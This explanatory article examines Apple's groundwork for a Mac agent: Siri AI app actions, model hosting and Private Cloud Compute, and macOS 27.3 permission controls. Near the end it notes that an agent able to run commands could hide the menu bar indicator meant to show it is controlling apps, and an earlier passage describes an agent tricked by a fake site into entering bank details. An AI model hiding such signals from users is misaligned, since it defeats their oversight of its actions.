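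Most people will have to wait for the integrations with outside apps. Developers can test them internally now, but Apple won't accept apps that use them into its App Store until the spring, according to *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026). Tsai quotes a developer who complains that there is no sign of Siri AI coming to iPhones in the European Union. *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (Radar Digital, 2026) also reports daily limits and future charges for heavier use, but Radar Digital is a minor outlet and the other coverage mentions neither.

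### What became of the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. A company that offers its calendar service through MCP can serve any AI app that supports the protocol, without building a separate connection for each one.

9to5Mac's *Apple working on MCP support to enable agentic AI* (September 2025) reported that Apple had added early code for MCP to the macOS 26.1 beta. The code would connect the protocol to App Intents, so that outside assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude could use actions that Mac apps had already declared. 9to5Mac called the support "very incipient" and warned that a launch could be some way off.

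The preparations were still in the near-final version of macOS 26.1, though Apple hadn't announced them, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple releases macOS Tahoe 26.1 RC, here’s what’s new*. Apple later adopted MCP in version 26.3 of Xcode, its software for writing apps, as part of new features for coding agents. When the macOS 26.4 beta came out, 9to5Mac still described wider MCP support in macOS as only a possibility.

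Some coverage of Apple's June 2026 developer conference described MCP as going system-wide. However, Apple's *App Intents updates* lists 15 changes for that month, and none mentions MCP. The safest conclusion is that Apple supports MCP for programming in Xcode, and that a connection between MCP and App Intents remains unconfirmed.

The November preview opens apps to Siri AI, while the 2025 code was meant to open them to other companies' assistants, so the preview doesn't settle the matter. Apple did choose a shared format for its skills, and the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, whom Tsai quotes, expects agents such as Claude and Codex to be able to read them too, though the instructions in a skill are of limited use to an agent that can't call the actions they describe.

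Apple's agent wouldn't need MCP to use App Intents. MCP would be more useful for reaching online services that have no Mac app.

### The gap between Siri AI and a full agent

Like an agent, Siri AI in the 27.3 betas can choose and take several actions to complete one request. The two differ in how long they can keep working, how much they can plan for themselves and which apps they can operate.

According to MacDailyNews, the current Siri answers or acts and then waits for the next request. Since June, Apple has let apps keep an action running in the background and report its progress, which would suit a task such as exporting a long video. Tracking a refund is different, because the agent has to start again by itself each morning and decide whether to do anything. Users can already set up Apple's Shortcuts app to repeat fixed steps automatically, but those steps won't help if the shop replies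 with an unexpected question.

An agent also has to keep a record between conversations of what the user wants, what it has done, what it is waiting for and when to give up. Siri AI can search old emails and messages, so it could probably find the one in which the shop promised a refund. But Apple presents this as a way to find information, not to keep track of unfinished work. One of the June changes would help an agent that runs on several devices. Developers can give a piece of content the same identifier on every device, so a person can start a task on one and continue it on another.

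The gap between Siri AI and an agent is narrowest for work across several apps. The sneakers request already involves three apps. But a skill covers a task that a developer has foreseen. If a user wants to compare a hotel bill with a bank statement and enter the difference in a spreadsheet, no single developer is responsible for the whole job. Siri AI may be able to combine the actions that apps declare without a skill, but Apple warns developers that the assistant may need guidance on complex requests.

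An agent would add the most in apps that declare no actions. Siri AI can read such an app's screen and answer questions about it, but it can't press the buttons. A user with an old accounting program could ask what a chart means but would still have to enter invoices by hand. A computer-use agent could try to enter them without any help from the program's maker.

### Declared actions compared with operating the screen

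A declared action is more predictable than a series of clicks. Its inputs have fixed types, it keeps working if the developer moves a button, and the app reports an error if something goes wrong. Errors also have fewer chances to compound, because one call can replace the ten or so clicks it might take to book a table.

Permissions are also easier to manage because each action has a name and a purpose. Apple could let an agent read calendar events, for example, but require approval before it deletes one. If an agent clicks on the screen instead, macOS can identify which app received the click but has no simple way to determine what the click will do. Developers can already make an action ask for confirmation. In June, Apple added a way to require confirmation before sensitive changes to shared content, as well as support for undoing an action. Both additions work only if developers adopt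 them. 9to5Mac's account of the Tessie test describes a request for access to the app, not to a particular action.

Declared actions can still go wrong. Siri AI might choose the wrong contact, and the app would send the message to that person as instructed. An app might also report success before the job is finished, so an agent would still need to check important results.

The larger weakness is that declared actions cover only what developers expose. Apple tells developers to choose which actions and content to make available, and most will start with the common ones. A photo editor might declare an action to crop a picture but leave out an obscure colour setting that a user needs. Some companies may also hold actions back because they want customers to open the app and see offers and advertisements. Anders Borum, another developer whom Tsai quotes, is extremely happy with the changes but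 would like to be able to offer some actions only to Siri AI, because an action that suits Shortcuts doesn't always suit an assistant.

The sensible design is to use a declared action when one exists and the screen otherwise. This would fit Apple's request for an agent that chooses the right tool for each step, and the work developers are doing now for Siri AI could also benefit the agent.

### Which parts of the November listing need more

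App Intents covers part of what Apple describes in the listing for a senior engineering manager, but almost every item also needs something else.

| Ability in the listing | What App Intents can provide | What else an agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Working across apps | Actions and content that developers have declared | Control of the screen or the accessibility interface for everything else |
| Browsing the web | Opening pages and managing tabs and bookmarks | A way to read any page and use its forms |
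| Running commands | Only commands that an app offers as an action | A command line and a sandbox |
| Writing and debugging code | Individual actions in a programming app | Access to the project's files and a safe place to run the code |
| Calling services | Services whose apps declare suitable actions | API access and the user's credentials |
| Planning and using subagents | Skills for tasks that developers have foreseen | A planner that can divide up unfamiliar work and combine the results |

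Access to the user's data may be less of an obstacle. Viticci (2026) writes in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that Siri AI already has access comparable to Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that lets an app read and change nearly all files. If so, Apple mostly needs to expand what the assistant can do with that data and how long it can work unattended.

Of the capabilities an agent would add, general-purpose computer use depends least on App Intents. Apple's August job ad for an engineer to build computer-use APIs is more relevant to this capability than anything in the 27.3 preview.

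## Which models could run the agent, and where the user's data would go

No report identifies the model that would run Apple's agent, though the November listing reportedly names the Apple Foundation Models team, which builds Apple's own AI models, as a partner. The passages that The Straits Times reprinted don't specify whether the model would run on the Mac or on a server.

The models behind Siri AI are the best guide to which models could run the agent, because Apple has published where they run and what they are for. Apple may well replace them before it releases an agent.

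### The models behind Siri AI

Apple introduced its third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM) in June 2026. The five models power the new Siri and the rest of Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core (3 billion parameters) | On the device | General text and image understanding |
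| AFM 3 Core Advanced (20 billion) | On Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple-silicon servers | General server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple-silicon servers | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | Agentic tool use, complex reasoning |

A model normally has to fit in a computer's working memory. Apple avoids this limit with Core Advanced by keeping the full model in flash storage and loading only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit each request.

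Cloud Pro is the obvious candidate for an agent because Apple already assigns it tasks that use tools. In published tests, Apple's graders rated Cloud Pro's text answers about 10% more satisfying than AFM 3 Cloud's and its image understanding about 14% more satisfying, but neither figure measures how well it can operate a computer.

### What Gemini contributes

Apple and Google announced in a joint statement in January that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). In June, Apple described an arrangement other than Siri passing people's requests to Gemini, which is how the January statement could be read.

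Apple AI executive Amar Subramanya said Apple trained its models on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). In this refinement method, called distillation, one model answers many questions and another learns from the answers. The finished model runs separately, so the Gemini service doesn't receive the user's request.

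Subramanya was describing the four models built for Apple silicon. How much Cloud Pro is based on Gemini is less clear, though Apple writes that all its models began from a common foundation and that it built them in collaboration with Google. Google also supplies the data centres where Cloud Pro runs, so an agent that used this model would depend on Google's hardware even if no request reached Gemini.

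### On the device, on a server or elsewhere

Apple says in its September 2026 privacy statement that, for example, a model on the device prioritizes notifications, while a request to generate an image goes to a server in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Siri can also search the web for current information, and users can turn on Extensions that handle some requests outside PCC.

The system makes this choice in the background. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues tested an earlier version of macOS in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) and found that proofreading stayed on the Mac, while summarising an email used PCC. They found no setting that would restrict Apple Intelligence to local models. Users can afterwards look up what happened in the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, which they turn on in System Settings and can export as a file.

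### Private Cloud Compute, step by step

A server needs to read a request to answer it, so Apple can't protect AI requests the way it protects iMessage, where only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that instead limits what the server can do with the data and how long the server can keep it.

1. The device assembles a request from the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. For an agent, the prompt would include the user's goal and whatever the agent had just read or seen.
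2. The device attaches a single-use token, which proves that it may use the service without identifying its owner. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
3. Apple's system offers the device a small group of servers. Each server supplies a cryptographic certificate and a measurement of the software it is running, a kind of digital fingerprint. The device compares the measurement with a public log of approved releases, and refuses to send data if there is no match.
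4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The equipment that routes the request doesn't have the keys.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes the data. As a further precaution, each server discards its storage keys when it restarts, which makes anything left on its disk unreadable.

Apple still collects some information about requests, such as their approximate size, the feature involved and the time taken, but says it can't link this to a person.

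Outside researchers can inspect the system because Apple publishes the software its servers run, along with some of the source code and tools for running a PCC server on a Mac. Nobody can remove a release from the public log without leaving a trace. If Apple added a version that secretly kept requests, it would have to list that version in the log, or people's devices would not use it.

In a talk for developers, Apple (2026) claimed that researchers had independently verified PCC's privacy protections. Dittmar and colleagues support part of that claim. They found that Apple's devices do use the published protocol, and that answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. But they could reuse some single-use tokens a few times, and they found that a server handling requests could potentially be used to link related ones. They also couldn't rebuild Apple's programs from source code to check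 that the two matched. They point out that deletion depends on the server's software, since encryption can't make a computer delete data it has read.

### The extension to Google Cloud

The research team finished its tests in March 2026, before Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centres. Apple (2026) has published an Ernst & Young report on its controls over how it sets up PCC servers, which covers a period that ended in April. Neither the tests nor the report is good evidence about the part of the system that runs Cloud Pro.

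That part uses different hardware. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of protection, from NVIDIA's graphics chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that the hardware isolates the data while the computer is working on it, and that the two companies made the software that hosts PCC open source so that others can examine it.

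Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company keeps complete control of the PCC software and that devices will trust only versions it has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, it requires proof from hardware made by at least two independent suppliers, so that one compromised supplier isn't enough to expose the data.

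These commitments are strong on paper, but Apple also wrote in June that the Google Cloud version would get its full protections gradually over the summer, and it promised an updated security guide later in the year. The servers most likely to matter for an agent are the newest part of PCC and have had the least outside scrutiny.

### What Private Cloud Compute does not protect against

PCC protects a request on its way to the model and while the model answers it. An agent then acts on the answer, often by sending information somewhere else.

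Even when PCC works as Apple designed it, an agent can still give a user's data to criminals. Suppose an agent is registering a small business with a new supplier and opens a fake copy of the supplier's website. It sends a screenshot of the form to PCC, and the model returns the next step, which is to enter the company's bank details. The server deletes the screenshot as promised, but the Mac types the bank details into the fake site.

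The same limit applies to legitimate services. If an agent puts a medical appointment into a shared work calendar, colleagues can read it. PCC also can't protect a record of the task that the agent keeps on the Mac, or a password that someone steals from the Mac. The PCC Report would list the agent's requests to the model, but not everything the agent typed into other companies' websites.

### Why an agent strains the arrangement

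A request to summarise an email contains only that email, but a screenshot can contain anything on the screen, including a message from a relative that appears while the agent is working on a spreadsheet. Screenshots therefore make it harder to meet Apple's stated aim of sending a model only the data it needs. The agent could crop the picture to one window or read the controls through the accessibility interface, but it couldn't always tell in advance which part of the screen mattered.

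Text isn't automatically more private than screenshots, because a script that fetches a month of mail as text may send the model far more personal information than a screenshot of one message would.

Screenshots can also identify the user. PCC hides the sender's name and IP address, but a picture of an inbox usually shows a name and an email address. In that case, the user's privacy depends on the server deleting the picture before anyone gains access to it.

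Long tasks are also difficult because PCC keeps nothing between requests. An agent that spent two weeks pursuing a refund would have to store its record of the task elsewhere. The Mac could keep the record and send the relevant parts to PCC with each request, but work would stop whenever the Mac was switched off. A server could continue the work at any hour, but it would have to keep personal data for two weeks, which PCC's current rules don't allow.

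Credentials make it harder to choose where to run the agent. On a Mac, a password manager could fill in a password without showing it to the model. If the agent ran on a server, the server would have to hold the user's credentials to sign in to a shop.

### A rough estimate for a 40-step task

Models process text in tokens, which are about three or four characters long in English. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can handle at once. Apple's *Adding server-side intelligence with Private Cloud Compute* lists a context window of about 32,000 tokens for outside developers using PCC, compared with about 4,000 on the device. WWDC Notes' *Build with the new Apple Foundation Model on Private Cloud Compute*, written by developers, puts the on-device figure at about 8,000 for newer devices.

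The following estimate assumes that:

- the agent makes one request to the model per step, with one new screenshot each time
- the goal, instructions and descriptions of tools take 2,000 tokens
- each screenshot takes 1,500 tokens and 0.5 MB
- the model writes 300 tokens per step, and the agent keeps all of them
- the Mac resends everything the model needs at each step, because the server has kept nothing.

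The screenshot figures are guesses, and Apple warns developers that larger images use more tokens and take longer to process.

If the agent keeps every screenshot, the context at the end of the task is

2,000 + 40 × (1,500 + 300) = 74,000 tokens.

If it keeps only the latest screenshot and the text from earlier steps, the context is

2,000 + 1,500 + 40 × 300 = 15,500 tokens.

| | Every screenshot kept | Only the latest kept |
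|---|---|---|
| Context at the end | 74,000 tokens | 15,500 tokens |
| Total sent over 40 requests | About 1.5 million tokens | About 370,000 tokens |
| Screenshots uploaded | About 410 MB | About 20 MB |

The totals are much larger than the final context because the Mac keeps resending the early material. If it keeps every screenshot, it sends the first to the server 40 times, the second 39 times, and so on, for 820 uploads in all.

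An agent that kept everything would fill the 32,000-token window after 16 steps. Keeping only one screenshot prevents this, but only if the model writes little. Apple's stronger reasoning settings use more of the window because the model writes out more of its thinking. If it wrote 1,000 tokens per step, the window would be full after 28 steps even with a single screenshot.

The agent could summarise its progress and start again with an empty context window. Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note on the on-device model, recommends this for long conversations and warns that a new session doesn't carry over the state of the old one. A summary can omit something that matters later, such as which of two similar invoices the agent has already entered.

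Apple's own agent may have a larger context window than outside developers get, and it may be exempt from the daily limit on PCC requests that applies to users of their apps. But someone still has to pay for the computing, and an errand that takes 40 requests uses a lot more of it than a summary that takes one.

### Apple's research on small screen-operating models

Running the model on the Mac would avoid most of these transfers. *Ferret-UI Lite* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple's researchers tried to build a model small enough to do so. The model has 3 billion parameters, like AFM 3 Core. It looks at a screenshot, writes a short plan and produces an action such as a tap or typing.

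To find a small button, the model first estimates where the button is. The system crops the picture around that point and enlarges it, and the model estimates again. The researchers trained the model on examples of people and other AI systems using apps, then rewarded it for choosing the right kind of action in the right place.

| Test | What it measures | Ferret-UI Lite |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | Finding controls on phones, computers and websites | 91.6% |
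| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding controls on detailed desktop screens | 53.3% |
| AndroidWorld | Completing 116 tasks in Android apps | 28.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Completing desktop tasks in up to 15 steps | 17.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | The same, in up to 50 steps | 19.8% |

On a third test of finding controls, OSWorld-G, the paper gives 61.2% in its abstract and 55.3% in its results, without explaining the difference.

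The model is much better at finding things than at completing tasks. When the researchers told it what to do at each step in an Android app, it chose the right action 86.6% of the time. When they gave it only the overall goal, the figure fell to 68.9%. Much of its weakness is therefore in planning. Letting it take more than three times as many steps on OSWorld-Verified raised its score by only 2.5 percentage points.

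Small models from other companies are also better at finding controls than at completing whole tasks. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters finds 93.2% of controls in a comparable test. On a set of complete tasks, an 8-billion-parameter version succeeds 22.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for an agent that uses Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ferret-UI Lite is also old by the standards of this field. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified, and the leading agents score higher. Apple doesn't appear to have published a successor to Ferret-UI Lite in 2026, so its current models may be considerably more capable than this research suggests.

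### Could the agent run wholly on a Mac?

A Mac can already run models much larger than Ferret-UI Lite. *BaseRT* (2026) reports tests of software that runs a 35-billion-parameter open model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on a Mac with an M5 Pro chip. The parameters alone take up about 17.5 GB, more than the memory of a 16 GB Mac. Apple's method of loading only part of Core Advanced could reduce the memory an agent needs, but Apple designed that model to load parts selected for each request and hasn't published results for long computer-use tasks.

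Another obstacle is that Apple advises developers to give the on-device model no more than three to five tools. The agent in the November listing would probably need more, because each route it combines may involve several tools.

On present evidence, a Mac could handle short, familiar jobs by itself, such as changing a setting or filling in a form from a contact card. It probably couldn't do everything in the listing reliably, especially on cheaper Macs. This could change by the end of 2027, because small models are improving quickly.

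A mixed design looks more practical because it would use each kind of model for what it does best. A server model could plan the task while a small model on the Mac finds the buttons and checks that each click worked. The Mac could then often send the server text, such as "the form has no field for a tax number", instead of a screenshot. Apple hasn't announced such a design.

### Apple's plans for agents on servers

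Apple is preparing to run some agent software on servers. Its 12 July job advertisement for a manager of "Agentic Infrastructure" describes a team building the next generation of "Private Cloud Compute inference and agentic services". The manager would turn successful prototypes into production systems that run in the cloud.

The advertisement doesn't mention Siri, the Mac or an agent that operates a computer. Part of the job is to encourage Apple's programmers to use AI tools, so some of the systems may be for employees. The advertisement is good evidence that Apple wants agents to run on its servers, but weak evidence that the Mac agent will run there.

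In an advertisement for a manager of agentic AI and reasoning, Apple says the team's work includes memory systems for agents, with privacy guarantees that rely on "on-device intelligence and Private Cloud Compute". It doesn't specify there whether an agent's memory would be stored on the device or on Private Cloud Compute servers. If it is stored on the servers, Apple will have to change its rule that they keep nothing after answering a request.

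## How macOS 27.3 controls an agent's access

An agent on a Mac needs permission from macOS before it can read protected files or operate other apps, wherever its model runs. Apple is changing how those permissions work in macOS 27.3, largely because of other companies' agents. The update was still in testing on 6 December 2026, when *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026) described the third beta.

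### How macOS asks for consent

Mac apps could once open almost any file their user could. Apple has since added consent checks for access to private data. Developers call the system TCC, short for Transparency, Consent and Control.

Suppose a note-taking app tries to open a file in the Documents folder for the first time. macOS holds the request and shows a dialog that names the app and the folder. If the user agrees, the app can open the file, and macOS records the answer so the dialog doesn't appear again. If the user refuses, the app gets an error.

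An app needs Automation permission to send Apple events to another app, and Accessibility permission to read and press another app's controls. Before 27.3, macOS had no permission dialog for some of the most private files, such as the databases behind Mail and Messages. An app could read them only if the user opened System Settings and turned on Full Disk Access, which covers nearly everything on the disk.

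The checks apply to typed commands too. *Crossing the Golden Gate* (Reguła, 2026) describes an attempt to list the contents of Firefox's data folder from Terminal. macOS 27 blocked it because Terminal didn't have Full Disk Access and Apple had extended its protection to the folders of certain apps, including Firefox. Terminal could open the folder of MacPass, a password manager that wasn't on Apple's list. macOS normally checks a command against the permissions of the app that launched it, so giving Terminal Full Disk Access also gives it to any agent that runs there.

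Apple also moved the file where macOS 27 stores the user's privacy decisions. According to Reguła, an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer alter those decisions.

### Why agents ask for the broadest access

An agent's developer can't know in advance what the agent will have to read, as a backup app's developer can, because that depends on what the user asks for. An agent that enters a business owner's invoices needs the mailbox, a folder for attachments, a spreadsheet app and a browser. If macOS showed a permission prompt for each of these as it came up, the agent might sit idle while the owner was at lunch, waiting for someone to click a button. One broad permission, granted in advance, avoids most of those interruptions.

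Developers also had few narrower permissions to ask for. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called Device Control and Data Access lets an app operate other apps. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that an app with the switch on can send email, edit contacts and photos, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any app. An agent that only presses buttons in a spreadsheet needs the same permission as one that runs the whole Mac.

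Apple gives a less sympathetic explanation on its support page *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, writing that some apps may ask for broad access "even when they don't need it". That is also plausible, since a developer who asks for everything at the start will get fewer complaints that a feature doesn't work.

Users often agree to requests for access without knowing what they are allowing. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, blames habits learned on the iPhone, where Meta's Muse can't read users' iMessages even if they approve every request it makes. On a Mac, they can give it access to almost the whole disk. Gruber had no figures on how many people had unknowingly given such access, and asked Apple's shop staff to write in if they were seeing more complaints.

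### From the October notice to Private Folders

Apple announced its plans in a notice to developers on 2 October, which Gruber quotes at length. Apple wrote that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. The people those users exchanged messages with were also affected, though they hadn't consented. Apple promised controls that would require "very explicit user action", and argued that the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous.

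Apple also wrote that Full Disk Access bypasses its normal controls so that backup apps can work. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) calls that "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps with this permission on Voorhees's MacBook Pro were for backup. The others included app launchers, a news reader, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and a Madden NFL game. Voorhees still thought Apple's concern about agents was well founded, and worried mainly that Apple might restrict which kinds of apps could have the permission.

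Apple didn't do that in the betas that followed. On 10 November, *macOS could make Full Disk Access harder for apps to get* (Chawake, 2026) reported signs in the beta's code that apps would no longer appear automatically in the Full Disk Access list. Six days later, Apple released the second beta of 27.3 with the main changes.

In that beta, Apple split Device Control and Data Access into two parts. One, now called Accessibility, is for assistive technology such as screen readers. The other, System and App Protection Override, is for any other app that controls apps or the whole Mac, including most computer-use agents. According to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026), Apple told developers that the split would make it clearer to users what they were permitting. Apple also added a way to limit an app to chosen folders or apps.

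The third beta was out by 2 December. On 4 December, Pandey (2026) reported in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that a new feature called Private Folders lets an app request access to particular sensitive folders instead of the full disk. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) explains that the request shows users how many emails they would be exposing, and Levytam describes the same kind of count for messages. Seeing a figure such as 48,000 emails may make someone hesitate more than seeing the word "Mail".

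### Choosing folders or apps

To give an agent access, the user opens Privacy & Security in System Settings, selects the permission, clicks the Add button and picks the agent from the apps on the Mac. For most apps, macOS then lets the user choose between granting limited access and fully bypassing its protections.

Users can limit Full Disk Access to a set of protected folders. Apple advises them to check the app's setup instructions for the folders it needs, to ask the developer if they are unsure, and to wait until they know. The agent can then read those folders, and the normal protections still cover everything else.

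For System and App Protection Override, the user instead chooses apps and sets each one to Ask First or At Any Time, which determines whether the agent must ask before controlling it. The business owner could choose At Any Time for the spreadsheet app and Ask First for Mail. The agent could then fill in the invoice table unattended but would have to ask before using Mail. As Apple describes the setting, the owner would be approving control of Mail, not the wording or recipient of a particular message, so the agent could still send the total to the wrong accountant.

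A short list of apps can also give an agent more access than it appears to. An agent that controls a browser can use any website where the user has signed in. If it controls Terminal and Terminal has Full Disk Access, it could probably type a command to read files that the user never meant to share. Some apps are therefore much riskier to add than others, though the user adds them all with the same click.

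Users can change these lists later. Apple says they can limit an app that already has full access by removing it and adding it again.

### Bypassing the protections

A user who wants to give an agent full access clicks Bypass System Protections instead. Apple then requires the user to confirm each kind of access separately.

| | Full Disk Access | System and App Protection Override |
|---|---|---|
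| Limited choice | Chosen folders | Chosen apps, each with Ask First or At Any Time |
| Confirmations for a full bypass | Three | Five |
| Read, change, delete and export all data | Yes | Yes |
| View hidden and recently deleted photos | Yes | Yes |
| Browse websites as the user | Yes | Yes |
| Control the Mac, its apps and its settings | No | Yes |
| Monitor everything the user does | No | Yes |

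Each confirmation is a red OK button. *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026) compares clicking these buttons to initialling every paragraph of a legal document. The button that grants the permission doesn't work until the user has clicked every OK button. The user must then enter a password and click Modify Settings.

Access to files could let an app browse the web as its user because browsers store small files that websites use to recognize someone who has already signed in. A program that copies these files may be able to enter the account without a password. According to Heer, Apple mentions bank and medical accounts in this part of the dialog.

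The two extra confirmations for System and App Protection Override cover what an app can do while the Mac is in use. With a full bypass, the app can see every window, including those in the background, and record every keystroke. A computer-use agent needs to see windows much more than it needs to record keystrokes, but the full permission includes both.

### Fourteen steps or nine clicks

Bloomberg counted 14 steps in the process of giving ChatGPT this kind of control, up from four. Wojciech Kulik, a Mac developer, counted nine clicks to grant the permission. The figures are compatible because they count different things.

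Apple's instructions for a full bypass of System and App Protection Override break down like this:

1. Open System Settings.
2. Click Privacy & Security.
3. Click System & App Protection Override (Apple uses an ampersand).
4. Click the Add button.
5. Select the agent.
6. Click Bypass System Protections.
7. Confirm access to all data.
8. Confirm access to hidden and deleted photos.
9. Confirm browsing as the user.
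10. Confirm control of the Mac.
11. Confirm monitoring.
12. Click the button that allows the override.
13. Enter a password.
14. Click Modify Settings.

That makes 14, the same as Bloomberg's total, though Bloomberg may have divided the process differently. Nine are clicks made after the right settings page is open, excluding finding the agent on the disk and typing the password. The earlier figure of four would cover opening System Settings, going to Privacy & Security, choosing the permission and turning on a switch beside the app's name.

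By the same method, a full bypass for Full Disk Access takes 12 steps because it has two fewer confirmations. The user completes these steps once for each app, not each time the agent works. Apple lists no red confirmations for choosing individual folders or apps, so this safer option will also be quicker for many people.

Part of the increase comes from changes to how users add an app to the Full Disk Access list, rather than from warnings. Tsai (2026) explains in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* that since 2019 macOS had usually added an app to the list once the app tried to open a protected folder, so the user only had to click a switch. In the second beta, Tsai had to find the app on the disk, as Chawake's report had suggested. Apple had also removed the option to drag an app's icon into the list, a shortcut that many developers recommended to their customers.

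### Exemptions and earlier permissions

Some apps can avoid the new screens. Developers of disk backup apps and assistive technology can request an entitlement, a right Apple grants a particular app to use a restricted feature. New users of an app with the entitlement get the same setup process as before 27.3. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that Apple has said known apps keep their old behaviour for now without an entitlement, and that more details will follow. Dave Nanian, who develops the backup app SuperDuper, found that it still worked in the second beta.

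Neither entitlement is meant for agents. An agent might use the accessibility interface much as a screen reader does, but Apple sorts apps by purpose, not technology. Voice control software for people who can't use a mouse qualifies, but an agent that does the same clicking for someone who can use a mouse and prefers not to would presumably have to go through the longer process. Some products could fit both categories, because an agent that takes spoken instructions may be the best assistive technology some people have ever had.

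Permissions that users granted before the update stay in force. Users don't have to set up all their apps again, but those who gave Muse or another agent Full Disk Access without understanding it, the people Apple described in its October notice, won't see the new warnings. The agent keeps its access, though they may notice a red stop sign beside it in the Files & Folders settings, where Tsai saw one next to apps with Full Disk Access. Viticci also reports that the second beta had a menu bar list of apps with that permission.

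### The menu bar indicator

Apple also added a blue indicator that appears in the menu bar when one app is controlling another through System and App Protection Override. An owner who was reading when an agent started clicking in Mail would have a chance to notice.

However, many ordinary utilities control other apps all day. Pogorelec quotes a tester who understood the need for warnings but found the indicator "super annoying" for tools such as window managers, which move and resize other apps' windows. Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026) quotes a more serious objection from Gruber, who had used the new controls for a week and otherwise liked them. He argued that if trusted utilities keep the indicator on all the time, it won't help anyone spot an unusual app and may even make them miss one.

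Gruber's objection is hard to answer with Apple's current design. The light comes on for both a window manager and an unfamiliar agent, so it shows only that some app is in control. Apple could let users turn it off for apps they trust.

Testers soon found an undocumented Terminal command to hide the indicator. In the third beta, the command instead left a smaller white icon where the indicator had been, according to TecStudio's *macOS 27.3 beta 3* (2026), which also reports a new way to hide the icon. An agent that can run commands could presumably change the same setting, so the indicator is more useful for monitoring a well-behaved agent than for catching a hostile one.

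### The missing API, and what Private Folders adds

Tsai's main criticism of the second beta was that Apple gave developers no API for the new choices. An app couldn't specify which folders it needed or check which ones the user had chosen. The developer had to write instructions for the user to follow in System Settings. If the user picked the wrong folder, the agent might report that there were no invoices when it couldn't access the folder that held them.

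Private Folders solves much of this problem because an app can now request access itself, and the user can answer a specific question instead of following a set of directions. The feature only covers folders, though, so it doesn't help an agent that needs to control two particular apps. A folder can also contain far more than the task requires. For example, an agent looking for October's invoices might get access to ten years of emails when it needs only ten messages.

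Tsai would also like a read-only option, which would let an app search someone's mail but not delete it. Apple's support page lists no such setting. Read-only access would suit an agent that summarises messages or looks up receipts, and would limit the damage from a mistaken command. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending what it read to someone else. Tsai uses a separate program to block most apps from using the network, but an agent whose model runs on a server can't work without the network.

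Tsai also complains that users must still grant Automation, Accessibility, Bluetooth and folder access separately, when an app could ask for all of them in one dialog. Apple already offers something similar on Macs that an organisation manages, where administrators can choose default permissions for an app, including Accessibility, the camera and the microphone. The employee sees a single request with the organisation's name and its reason for asking. Clicking Allow applies all the defaults, and clicking Not Now brings back the separate dialogs.

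The permissions also don't always work, and an agent that depends on several of them has more that can fail. Tsai still gets support requests from customers who add an app to a permissions list but don't see it appear. The usual fix is a Terminal command that resets the permissions. When that fails, users may have to turn off one of the Mac's core protections temporarily and then grant every permission again. Tsai has known cases in which only reinstalling macOS helped.

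### Are the warnings accurate?

Kulik argues that the new dialog is misleading and even false in places, and never clearly explains what the permission is for. The first three confirmations are the same for both permissions, so a user might conclude that System and App Protection Override includes Full Disk Access. Tsai found that it doesn't seem to, although an app could reach some of the same data by controlling other apps. The dialog therefore gives users a fair idea of what could happen to their data, but doesn't explain well what the permission does.

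It is also a poor guide to what a particular app will do. The developer of Maccy, a free clipboard manager, wrote in a comment Tsai quoted that the app needs the permission only to simulate the paste keystroke, because macOS has no API for pasting. Someone installing Maccy still has to confirm that it can monitor everything they do. Limiting Maccy to individual apps doesn't help much, since people want to paste into all of them. Another developer, Matt Ronge, complained that the dialog "makes remote desktop apps look like malware".

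Apple could reasonably reply that it knows what a permission allows, but not what an app will do with it. Heer makes this argument for Apple using the example of Unclack, a small app that mutes the microphone while its user types. Unclack has to monitor the keyboard, and macOS has no good way to distinguish it from a program that steals passwords. But Heer also warns that people who see alarming messages for harmless utilities may stop taking them seriously. They may have already clicked through the same five confirmations for a clipboard manager before an agent requests access.

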